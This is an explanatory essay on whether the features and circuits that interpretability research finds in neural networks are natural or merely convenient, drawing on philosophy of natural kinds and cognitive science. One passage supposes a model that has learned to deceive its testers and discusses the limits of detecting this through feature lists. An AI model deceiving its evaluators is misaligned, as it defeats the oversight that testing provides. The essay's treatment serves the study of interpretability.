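# Are the Abstractions Found in Neural Networks Natural or Merely Convenient?

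## What are the abstractions in question, and what would make them natural?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's general form and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that designers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone with access to the network can read every parameter and still not know how it produces its outputs.

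So researchers describe networks in larger units. For example, they report that a certain pattern inside a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or that two of its components work together to carry out a task. Each of these statements is an abstraction, a description that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. Researchers disagree about whether these abstractions mark divisions that exist in the network or in the world it learned from, or are useful summaries that would have been different if another method or observer had produced them.

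### From numbers to an algorithm

Suppose a small network classifies pictures that each show one shape (a circle, a triangle or a square) in red, blue or green. Its answer must give both colour and shape, such as "blue triangle". The input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. The first layer computes a hundred weighted sums of those numbers and replaces any negative sum with zero. In symbols, it turns the list $x$ into a new list $h = \max(0, Wx + b)$, where the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ are parameters. Further layers do the same to the list they receive, and the last one produces nine scores, one for each possible answer.

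The list $h$ that a network computes at one layer for one input is called an activation, and each of its hundred positions is called a neuron. Large language models have extra components for moving information between words, but their activations are also lists of numbers, though much longer ones.

Nothing in the list has a label. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, who helped found this line of research, compared the situation to taking apart a compiled computer program. The program's memory is one long run of bytes, and an engineer has to decide how to divide it into variables before asking what any variable means.

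The most obvious candidate for a variable is a single neuron. Barez and colleagues describe a clean case in a language model, where a neuron's value would be large whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and increasing it would shift the output towards blue things. Many neurons instead respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers have turned to patterns across many neurons. A direction is one such pattern, which combines neurons in fixed proportions, such as a lot of neuron 3, a little of neuron 41 and less of neuron 77.

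A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for some property of the input, but they often use the term more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions, the dictionary entries that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the components of circuits.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and a stronger presence of the concept means a larger component along that direction. The weak version applies this claim to some of the features a network uses, and the strong version applies it to all of them.

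If the strong version held for the shape network, its activation for a blue triangle would be roughly a sum, $h \approx \alpha_1\phi_{\text{blue}} + \alpha_2\phi_{\text{triangle}}$, where each $\phi$ is a direction and each $\alpha$ is the amount of that direction. Features can have other forms. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) mentions language models that place the days of the week around a circle. A single direction has two ends, so it can't form a circle.

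To find out whether the shape network has a feature for blue, a researcher might begin with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property chosen in advance. The researcher collects the activations for a thousand pictures, marks which pictures were blue, and fits a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum is high for blue pictures and low for the rest. If the probe also does well on new pictures, the activations contain information about whether a picture is blue, though the network may or may not use it.

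A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. The standard training procedure minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $z$ lists how much of each entry goes into the sum. The first term is the error in the rewriting. The second is the total amount of dictionary in use, and $\lambda$ sets how much that total counts. The dictionary is usually several times larger than the activation, because its designers assume superposition: the network fits more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, by letting their directions overlap a little. After training, someone looks at the pictures that switch an entry on most strongly and gives the entry a name.

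In an intervention, researchers change one of the network's internal values and observe the effect on its output. For example, they could show the shape network a red triangle, subtract the red direction from the activation, add the blue one, and run the remaining layers. If the network answers "blue triangle", the later layers respond to the blue direction. For Barez and colleagues, a pattern counts as a feature only if it predicts the concept and also causally affects how the network responds to it.

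These tools support claims of very different strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out six levels. The first and weakest claim about blue is that some decoder can guess the colour better with the activation than without it. The second is that a decoder of a stated type, such as a weighted sum, can read the colour accurately. The third is that a method has recovered the exact direction involved. The fourth requires the network to behave as before when the rewritten activation replaces the original, and the fifth requires that changing the feature changes the behaviour by the route the researcher proposed. The sixth and strongest requires the account to predict what the network will do under changes that weren't used to construct the account.

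Identifying features explains little about how a network gets from input to answer. To explain this, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that they think is responsible for a particular behaviour. They draw it as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show information passing between them. In the shape network, one path might run from pixel colour to the blue direction and another from edges and corners to the triangle direction, with both feeding the score for "blue triangle". Described without the neurons, this circuit is an algorithm that finds the colour, finds the shape and combines them. A different algorithm would give the same answers by comparing the picture with nine stored templates and choosing the closest. Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

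### Two questions about one description

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used coloured shapes to illustrate a difficulty in the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three values for each. Six directions then describe the representation completely. But an SAE with enough latents can learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, and reconstruct the activations just as accurately.

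The standard training objective even favours the dictionary of nine. Suppose the blue and triangle directions have length one and are at right angles, and a blue triangle contains one unit of each. The dictionary of six needs 1 + 1 = 2 units to represent it. The dictionary of nine has a single entry for it, midway between the two directions, and needs only $\sqrt{2}$ units, about 1.4.

The question of which dictionary is right could be about the network. A description is natural to the network if its divisions match those in the network's own computation, in which case different sound methods should find it. If the later layers use colour and shape separately, six is the better count. If nothing in the later layers favours either count, both dictionaries are convenient descriptions, meaning that each helps with prediction, control or understanding but has a rival that would work equally well.

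The question could also be whether a concept is natural to the world, meaning that it corresponds to structure in the environment, so that differently built learners should arrive at it. In these pictures, colour and shape vary independently, and they would do so even if nobody had ever trained a network on them.

People use "feature" both for the pattern inside a model and for the property in the world, which makes the two questions easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a distinction that philosophers of mind already use between the vehicle, which is the internal item that carries information (such as a direction), and the content, which is what the information is about (such as a bridge in San Francisco). "Natural to the network" is then a claim about vehicles, and "natural to the world" is a claim about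 contents.

Researchers disagree about whether a network has a single correct division into parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* how best to carve a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues object that the phrase assumes one natural decomposition, whatever the researcher wants to explain. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and would expect different purposes to call for different decompositions.

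A description can be natural to the network, to the world, to both or to neither. Olah mentions neurons in an image network that detect cars. Suppose that whenever later layers use information about cars, they get it from this one detector. Wheels, doors and windscreens also occur together in the world, so almost any system that learned to predict street scenes would benefit from the concept of a car. On those assumptions, the car detector is natural to both the network and the world.

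An image network can also learn to recognise fish by looking for human fingers, because so many photographs of fish show an angler holding one up. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a case where models rely on accidental correlations in their training data. The unit that detects gripping fingers as a sign of fish may be a real part of the computation, and removing it may ruin the network's performance. But the link between fingers and fish comes from how people photograph fish, and a learner trained on underwater film would not form it, so the unit is natural only to the network. Smith gives a purer example, a variable that counts how many times some internal procedure has run. It would have a definite function but represent nothing in the input.

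For the opposite case, suppose the shape network is the template matcher, with nine neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. A probe for blue will succeed by adding up the neurons for blue circles, blue triangles and blue squares, since the total is high exactly when the picture is blue. But no later step in the network uses that total. Blue is still natural to the world (granting that colour is), but a description of this network in terms of "blue" doesn't match how it computes. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives a chess example. A network might always move its knights legally without containing anything that represents the rule, because many small heuristics together produce legal moves.

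Some researchers define a feature as any function of the input. Olah objects that this definition counts even a "car and cat detector" as a feature. A probe for "car or cat" could work well. But if the network handles cars and cats separately at every later step, and nothing outside the network groups them either, the description is natural in neither sense. It could still be convenient for someone who wants to keep both out of a photo collection.

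Neither sense of "natural" requires that people be able to understand the result. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts with no natural human description. A network could divide cleanly into parts that match real structure in its environment, and researchers might still have no words for those parts.

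### What hangs on the answers

A company may want to know whether its new model has learned to deceive its testers. It could list all the model's features and check whether each is safe, a plan Smith discusses and doubts. A complete check would need a list that is natural to the network. An SAE is a stand-in for the network and may lack a mechanism that the network has. Barez and colleagues conclude that failing to find deception in a stand-in does not show that the model is free of it. Someone with a more modest aim, such as steering the model away from one topic, may be content with a convenient description and have no reason to care about alternatives.

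Then the company trains another model from a different seed (the random starting point of a training run), on more data and perhaps with a different design. The first description was natural to its network, but that alone gives no reason to expect the same features in the second. The finger detector, for example, was real but may never appear again. If a concept is natural to the world, there is a reason to look for it in the new model, because both models learned from the same world. A different direction may represent it, though, and researchers would then have to find that direction. Researchers call the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits universality. If it is false, even a complete understanding of one model may not extend to others.

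The answers also bear on whether people can expect to understand models more capable than themselves. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gives Hubinger's reading of Olah's guess about how interpretability changes as models improve. On this reading, Olah expected very simple models to be easy to interpret and somewhat larger ones to be harder, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. He expected concepts to become crisper as models improve further, up to about human level, and then to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

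How much trouble this would cause depends partly on where the alien concepts come from. If they describe structure in the world that is simple enough for a human mind to grasp, people could learn them from the model, as students learn the concepts of a new science. Sharkey and colleagues hope to learn about protein folding this way, from networks that predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided. If the concepts researchers find in today's models are mostly conveniences that suit human interests and have many rivals, then success with these models is much weaker evidence about the prospects for stronger ones.

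## What do philosophers say makes a category real rather than conventional?

Philosophers call a category that follows a division in nature a natural kind. Gold and electrons are standard examples. Weeds are a conventional category, since gardeners apply the word to whatever plants they don't want. Most people accept that these cases differ, but philosophers disagree about what makes them different, and their answers lead to different verdicts on whether the features researchers report in neural networks are natural kinds.

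### Categories that support prediction

Much of the modern debate starts from a puzzle that Nelson Goodman set out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Pick some future time $t$. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald first examined after $t$. Goodman called a category projectible if its observed cases support predictions about new ones. Counting favourable cases can't explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" isn't.

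The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word defective, because whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise".

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. He held that "green" is a better category than "grue" because people have used "green" in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". An obvious objection is that the color of emeralds doesn't depend on the history of English. Goodman could answer that he was describing how people separate good inferences from bad ones, and that no deeper justification was available. He later wrote of "relevant" rather than "natural" kinds. On this view, a record of use is the only possible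 evidence for a category, and there is no further fact about whether the category is real or merely convenient.

W. V. Quine looked to biology for what distinguishes green from grue. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that green things strike them as similar while grue things don't. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions. But that selection happened before $t$, when a creature that grouped things by grue would have done just as well. Quine accepted that he was using induction to explain the success of induction. He saw no harm in this, because he didn't think philosophers could justify science from outside it. He also regarded inborn categories as provisional. Colour helps people find food but matters little in fundamental physics, and chemists group substances by molecular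 structure, whatever they look like. So for Quine, a category can begin as a convenience, and its place in a successful theory is the evidence that it is real.

Goodman's problem also applies to the network that recognises fish by the fingers holding them. If every training photograph of a fish also shows fingers, "fish" and "fish with fingers" fit the data equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one the network learns.

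David Lewis thought that the difference between green and grue does not depend on people. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he allowed that there is a property for every possible collection of things, however arbitrary. Only a few of these properties are natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble one another. The perfectly natural ones are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in perfectly natural terms. Green is not perfectly natural, but it is more natural than grue because its definition is shorter.

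Lewis defended this idea by showing what it helps explain, such as what a law of nature is. He took laws to be the regularities in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with strength. But if theories could use any vocabulary, any theory could be made simple. We could invent a predicate $F$ that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. "Everything is $F$" is then about as short as a theory can be, and it implies everything the original did. So simplicity is a useful standard only if the theories are written in terms of natural properties.

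Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that, if Lewis is right, scientists could meet all their own standards and still use the wrong vocabulary without any sign of the error. Lewis had already partly answered this by arguing that physicists propose properties and laws together, so evidence for the laws is also evidence for the properties. This helps only someone who already trusts that simple, strong theories use roughly the right vocabulary. Of the positions in this section, Lewis's gives convenience the smallest role. A researcher may pick a natural property because it is convenient, but that choice plays no part in making the property natural.

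### Kinds with causes behind them

Lewis's scale gives little practical help with a biological species, whose members may have no single interesting property in common. Richard Boyd developed an alternative in essays from the late 1980s. Robins tend to share a size, a song, a way of nesting and a red breast. A robin can lack any of these, but the traits usually go together because robins interbreed, descend from common ancestors and develop in similar ways. Boyd called such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. The mechanism explains why the category supports predictions, such as expecting the song after seeing the red breast. The parts of a car also occur together because of a mechanism, in this case manufacturing.

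To show that a cluster is real, a researcher must establish that its properties reliably occur together and that a mechanism explains why. Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that the second requirement reintroduces human interests, because someone has to decide where one mechanism stops and the next begins, and how much two mechanisms can differ and still be of the same type. Boyd could accept much of this, because he saw natural kinds as a fit between the causal structure of the world and what a particular discipline is trying to do. Biologists choose their questions, but the world's causal structure determines whether the category "robin" helps answer them, so a category can be real even though people chose it.

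John Dupré went further in a 1981 paper and then in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). Botanists at the time placed onions and garlic in the lily family. A cook has no use for that grouping and a florist has little, but both sort plants by real similarities. Dupré concluded that many classifications that cut across one another are equally real and that none has special authority. He called this view promiscuous realism.

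Critics worry that if every useful classification is real, then "real" just means "useful". Dupré replies that a classification can fail. Sorting mushrooms by colour, for example, doesn't reliably predict which are edible. He allows many classifications, but each needs evidence that its members are alike in the respect that matters. This doesn't make any two classifications of the same thing equally good. The cook and the botanist can both be right because they are asking about different similarities. But two researchers who disagree about whether a network computes colour separately from shape are asking about the same similarity, so they can't both be right.

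### Patterns that make a description shorter

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion that doesn't require a mechanism. He presents six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots and showing some version of five evenly spaced black bars. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The picture contains a real pattern if it can be sent in fewer bits, and is random otherwise. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) discusses the same example.

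The pictures differ in how much noise Dennett added, from 1 per cent of the dots to 50. Suppose each dot has a probability $p$ of being the wrong colour. A sender can transmit "bar code", which takes a few dozen bits at most, and then the corrections. With the best possible code the corrections take about

$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits. At 1 per cent noise that is 73 bits, so the bars save a great deal. At 10 per cent it is 422, at 25 per cent 730, and at 50 per cent the full 900. In the last picture the pattern has gone, even though a program that draws bars produced it.

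A sender using a cruder method might list the position of each wrong dot, at ten bits per position. With 10 per cent noise, about 90 dots are wrong, so the list takes 900 bits and saves nothing. The pattern is still real by Dennett's criterion, because a shorter description exists whether or not anyone has found it. In this respect his patterns don't depend on the observer.

Dennett imagined two people looking at the same noisy data. One uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both can win money by betting on what comes next. Dennett held that there need be no deeper fact that makes one pattern the true one, so a category can be real even if a person could reasonably have picked a different one.

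The criterion admits many patterns, including accidental ones. A finished record of coin tosses that happens to contain a long run of heads is compressible, but the run is an accident and doesn't help predict the next toss. James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened the criterion in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require a real pattern to be projectible, which rules out the run of heads. It must also be non-redundant, meaning that no other real pattern yields the same information with less computation. Roughly applied to pictures in which colour and shape vary independently, this second condition counts against treating "blue triangle" as a separate pattern, because "blue" and "triangle" already provide the same information.

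On Ladyman and Ross's version, no claim that a pattern is real is ever final, because nobody can check a candidate against every pattern that some possible device might exploit. They accept this and hold that any list of what exists is as provisional as the science that supports it. A scientist may choose the scale at which to look, such as molecules or markets, but that choice doesn't determine which patterns are there.

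### Explanations that depend on the question

The remaining accounts start from what people use categories for. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen analysed an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argued that such a question is incomplete without a set of alternatives and a standard of relevance. If "Why did the network answer 'blue triangle'?" means "and not 'red triangle'", the answer is about how the network handles colour. If it means "and not 'blue circle'", the answer is about how it handles shape. Van Fraassen concluded that a theory's success in explaining things is a reason to use it, but not to believe in its unobservable entities. In his view, accepting a theory only requires believing that it is right about what people can observe.

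Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied to van Fraassen in 1987 that with no limit on what counts as relevant, the positions of the planets could explain an assassination. Van Fraassen's defence is that accepted science limits which facts are relevant, and context picks among them. Kitcher and Salmon thought this only raised the question of what makes science's standard of relevance correct. Either way, on van Fraassen's view, explanatory success isn't evidence that a category is real, and a category people choose for convenience may or may not correspond to anything hidden.

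Angela Potochnik draws a more realist conclusion from the same dependence on purposes. Her *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) starts from the fact that many scientific models contain assumptions scientists know to be false, such as infinite populations in genetics. These assumptions help people see causal patterns, which are regular ways in which one thing depends on another. Every phenomenon embodies many causal patterns, and researchers' interests determine which one is worth describing. Potochnik argues that a false model can give real understanding because the pattern it displays is real, even though the model is inaccurate. On her account, the evidence for a pattern is that the dependence holds over a range of circumstances.

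Mazviita Chirimuuta is more doubtful that the pattern can be separated from the simplification. *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) examines how neuroscientists simplify the brain in order to study it. One example is the "simple cells" of the visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars at particular angles. Models that treat such a cell as adding up light over a small region predict its responses well when the animal sees bars and gratings, but much less well when it sees natural scenes. Chirimuuta calls such regularities "ideal patterns" because they result partly from the neurons and partly from how experimenters simplified the situation.

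A realist can point out that engineers use simple models of the motor cortex to let paralysed people move a cursor, which would be odd if the models described nothing. Chirimuuta can reply that this success comes from the whole setup engineers built around the model, often including a user who learned to adapt to it. On her view, success under controlled conditions is evidence about those conditions, and a category is partly real and partly made for convenience, in proportions that are hard to separate. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar worry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses one has already committed to the theory that features are sparse and linear.

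### Grammar in language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to actual networks, most fully in the case of grammar. A fluent English speaker continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that GPT-2, an early language model, favours the correct verb form in nearly all such sentences. A program that only counted short runs of words couldn't do this reliably. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that "subject" and "agreement" are real patterns in Dennett's sense. With these terms, a person can describe what the model will do far more briefly than with its activations alone.

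Two philosophers, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman (the co-author of the stricter criterion), asked in a commentary whether these patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suggested that the analogy with Conway's Game of Life, a favourite example of Dennett's, might be backwards, because the game produces complicated patterns from very simple rules, whereas human language has a tidy grammar produced by messy machinery. Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), uses a different example of Dennett's. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though most have never thought about it and probably nothing in their heads corresponds to that one belief. Attributing the belief to them still predicts what they will say. A grammatical category could be real in the same way, without matching any single mechanism.

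That reply leaves open whether any part of the model's computation deals with subjects alone. If "subject" is a real pattern in what a model produces, it may be natural to the world (here, to the language the model learned from), but this doesn't show that the model computes it separately. The template matcher from the shape example would pass the same test for "blue", because "it names the colour and the shape" is the shortest description of what it does, although no step in it deals with colour alone.

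Raphaël Millière, whose commentary *Keeping it real* appeared with the original article, wants to establish the stronger claim that a network runs the algorithm a linguistic theory proposes. Many statistical regularities count as real patterns, he observes, but a linguistic theory traditionally proposes a particular series of steps. To test for such an algorithm, a researcher runs the model on a sentence with a singular subject and again on one with a plural subject, then copies part of the second run's activation into the first. If that part encodes the subject's number, the verb should change exactly as the algorithm predicts, across many sentences. Millière knows that with a complicated enough translation between network and algorithm, almost any network could count as running almost any algorithm. He would therefore allow only simple translations and require the algorithm to predict the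 results of new interventions and unfamiliar inputs.

Futrell and Mahowald welcome these experiments but doubt that either a brain or a large network contains a circuit that computes a grammatical function exactly. They expect it to be a matter of degree which algorithm is the real one. This disagreement is more about how the experiments will turn out than about philosophy, since both sides could accept Dennett's criterion and still differ over how much of a network's inner workings a grammatical description will compress.

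It is also hard to say when an internal state represents something. Almost everything correlates with almost everything else, so a test based on correlation alone would find representations everywhere. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient. The state must carry information about a property, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state must help cause that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink used to print it. For someone navigating with the map, it represents only the streets, because the ink doesn't affect where they turn.

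### One decomposition or several?

Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophy of biology to object to the idea of a single natural decomposition. Biologists explain a neuron's firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and a circuit's behavior by the firing of its neurons. Both are mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. Researchers often count it as a failure to find the true units when a larger SAE splits one feature into several finer ones, but Williams and colleagues think it may only look like a failure because people assume that one true set exists.

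The analogy supports part of their conclusion. Ion channels and firing neurons don't compete, since each firing consists of channels opening and closing. If the coarse feature consists of the finer ones in the same way, researchers can keep both and use whichever suits their purpose. But some decompositions do compete. The shape network's two dictionaries, one with six directions and one with nine, come with opposite claims about whether later layers use colour separately. An intervention on colour alone could show that one of these claims is false, whatever the researchers' purpose. Boyd and Potochnik would both allow for this kind of failure, and Dupré does too.

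It is hard to say how machine-learning researchers see the matter. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classified five papers by whether they treat the structure in networks as found or constructed. Three treated it as constructed, and none fitted the view that science discovers structures that exist independently in nature. Because one person classified only five papers, the study illustrates how to ask the question but can't support a claim about the field.

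### Does success in prediction show that the features are real?

The best-known argument for realism about science is Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about things nobody has yet observed. If the theories were badly wrong, this success would be a miracle. So the theories are probably close to the truth, and the entities they describe, such as electrons, probably exist.

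Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could look for them. They apply the argument to neural networks twice. In the first application, the network takes the place of the theory. Networks do well on data they have never seen, which would be miraculous if their representations didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world that produced the data. In the second, the theory is a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it not to match what they call the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They conclude that people should be realists about features, and that the ur-explanation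 is unique. The two applications need separate tests, because the first is about what is natural to the world and the second is about what is natural to the network.

Both depend on probabilities that are easy to misjudge. Pizzochero and Ratti set out a version of the argument by the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom and André Curtis-Trudel, in which success is likely if a model captures its target and unlikely if it doesn't. Those two premises alone don't show that a successful model probably captures its target. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the features a method proposes is real, and that real features pass a predictive test 90 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. Then only about 15 per cent of the features that pass are real. The philosophers' version therefore also takes account of how often models succeed. If half of all the proposed features passed the test, the same two rates would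 imply that about 53 per cent of them were real, and about 95 per cent of those that passed. So anyone arguing from success needs to know how many explanations researchers tried and discarded.

Van Fraassen disputed the premise that success is unlikely without truth. He compared scientific theories to species. The unsuccessful ones have died out, so it is unsurprising that the survivors succeed. The comparison fits neural networks even better, because training adjusts parameters until predictions improve. This is Pizzochero and Ratti's main argument. Einstein chose general relativity partly for its principles, so its success in predicting how starlight bends wasn't due only to fitting data, whereas a network has only very general constraints apart from its data.

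They illustrate the point with a network that detects breast cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue. They trained it five times from different seeds, always on slides from one Dutch hospital, and measured how often it ranked a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. It did so 98 per cent of the time on slides from the same hospital that weren't used in training. This is weak evidence that the network had learned what cancer looks like, since it could have been relying on peculiarities in how that hospital stains its slides. On 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares its slides differently, it still did so 94 per cent of the time, which stains peculiar to the first hospital can't explain.

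Pizzochero and Ratti accept that the second result should raise confidence that the network has found real signs of cancer. They still deny that it supports a no-miracles argument, because the network succeeds by using patterns that training had already selected, and so they think training explains the success. This goes too far, because training explains only why the network relies on patterns that worked at the first hospital. For the same patterns to work at the second, the images from the two hospitals must have something in common. This could be the appearance of tumours, or something less interesting, such as the pair of dyes that both hospitals use.

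Their attempt to measure whether training had already covered the new images is also inconclusive. They score each image from 0 to 1 by its distance from the nearest training images, and treat a low score as a sign of coverage. At the second hospital, the median score is 0.11 for images the network got right and 0.19 for those it got wrong. But they measure distance in the network's own activations. A network that had learned to recognise tumours and ignore stains would also place the new images close to the old ones, so a realist would expect low scores too.

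The first application is therefore somewhat convincing when a network keeps succeeding after its circumstances change, but much less so when they stay the same. Even then, it supports only the conclusion that something in the network corresponds to something in the world. It doesn't show that the network has a separate feature for each property it responds to. The template matcher, for example, has no feature for blue.

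The second application is weaker as an argument for features in particular. The shape network's two dictionaries predict its activations equally well, so that test can't show which is right. Interventions may rule one out, but they may still leave more than one explanation. The complete record of the network's computation on an input predicts activations better than any other explanation, because it matches every one exactly. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation of the output. It meets all their conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation without mentioning features.

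Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the record as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. That is a sensible reason, but it is different from predictive success. Conciseness could be objective, as it is for Dennett, who asks only whether a shorter description exists. But whether a description is illuminating depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on its user's goals and existing concepts.

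## What does cognitive science say about where human abstractions come from?

If the value of an explanation depends partly on the concepts its reader already has, it matters where those concepts come from. One old answer was that they come from culture. The anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote in 1964 that a young child perceives the world as a continuum and learns from adults to divide it into separate, named things. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch thought this view would be reasonable only if the world had no structure of its own.

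### Categories that follow the world

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, call the world structured because attributes don't occur independently. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings. Some categories capture these correlations better than others. The cue validity of feathers for "bird" is the probability that something with feathers is a bird, and a category's cue validity is the sum of its attributes' cue validities. "Furniture" scores low because pieces of furniture share few attributes. "Kitchen chair" also scores low, because a seat and four legs are just as typical of other chairs. "Chair" scores highest of the three, and Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level the basic level.

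They tested the idea by asking 200 students to list attributes for 90 object names, with a minute and a half for each name. Each name went to 20 students, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. "Furniture" got 3 attributes, names such as "chair" and "lamp" averaged 9.0, and names such as "kitchen chair" averaged 10.3. Another group described the movements they make when using each object, and the counts, in the same order, were 1, 11.7 and 12.3. So a name like "chair" already brings to mind most of what people know about a piece of furniture, and a more specific name adds little.

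Cue validity has a technical problem. Every chair is a piece of furniture, so anything with a seat is at least as likely to be furniture as to be a chair. If every attribute counts, the total can never be lower for the wider category. Counting only the attributes that members share avoids this, but then someone has to decide how widely shared is enough. Corter and Gluck (1992) instead measured how much a category helps people guess the attributes of its members:

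$$\text{utility}(c) = P(c)\sum_k \left[P(f_k \mid c)^2 - P(f_k)^2\right].$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of objects that belong to category $c$, and each $f_k$ is a possible fact about an object, such as having a seat or lacking one. The squares appear because someone who guesses each fact as often as it occurs guesses $f_k$ with probability $P(f_k)$, and that guess is right with the same probability.

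Suppose a room contains four lamps and four chairs, two of them kitchen chairs. Every chair has five attributes that no lamp has, and only the kitchen chairs have a sixth. Someone who knows only that an object is furniture will guess 3.125 of the six attributes correctly on average. Hearing "chair" raises this to 5.5, and hearing "kitchen chair" raises it to 6. Multiplying each gain by the share of objects that the word covers gives 0 for furniture, 1.19 for chair and 0.72 for kitchen chair, so the middle level scores highest. Corter and Gluck report that their measure predicts the basic level for natural categories and for artificial ones that people learned in experiments.

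John Anderson made prediction the main purpose of categories in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He called his method rational analysis: work out the best solution to the problem the environment poses, and then check whether people behave accordingly. In his model, a learner who has seen $n$ objects and put $n_k$ of them in category $k$ gives a new object a starting probability of

$$\frac{c\,n_k}{(1-c)+c\,n}$$

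of belonging to that category, and $(1-c)/((1-c)+cn)$ of belonging to a new one. The constant $c$ is the probability that two objects chosen at random belong together. With $c = 0.3$ and ten objects seen, a category with six members starts at 0.49 and a new category at 0.19. The learner then multiplies each figure by the probability of the object's attributes in that category, so a sufficiently odd object founds a category of its own. Nobody has to tell the learner how many categories there are. But somebody does have to supply the list of attributes.

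### Plants and animals in different cultures

If human categories follow real divisions in the world, people in unrelated cultures should divide the same things in similar ways. The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that they do so for plants and animals. He found that traditional societies have a core of groups at about the level of oak or trout, which usually have short names and correspond to biological species or genera. He described these groups as "figuratively crying out to be named". The ornithologist Ernst Mayr had earlier reported that local people in New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he could distinguish. Atran, Medin and Ross, in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, conclude that all societies seem to classify living things in similar ways.

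Rosch had expected her students' basic level to match Berlin's, but it was one step higher, at "tree". They listed 9 attributes for "tree" and only 10.3 for names such as "oak". Rosch and her colleagues wondered whether a fish specialist would have known enough about trout and salmon to put the basic level where Berlin did. If so, the basic level depends on the observer's knowledge as well as on the world.

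Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, looked for the same difference in how people reason. They questioned students at Northwestern University and Itzaj Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest, who farm and hunt there and know its species well. A typical question for the students was how likely it is that all fish have a certain enzyme if all trout have it. Both the students and the Maya made confident inferences about all members of a category like trout or oak, but were much less confident about all fish or all trees. The students therefore treated the level of "oak" as the most useful for prediction, although they knew hardly anything about oaks.

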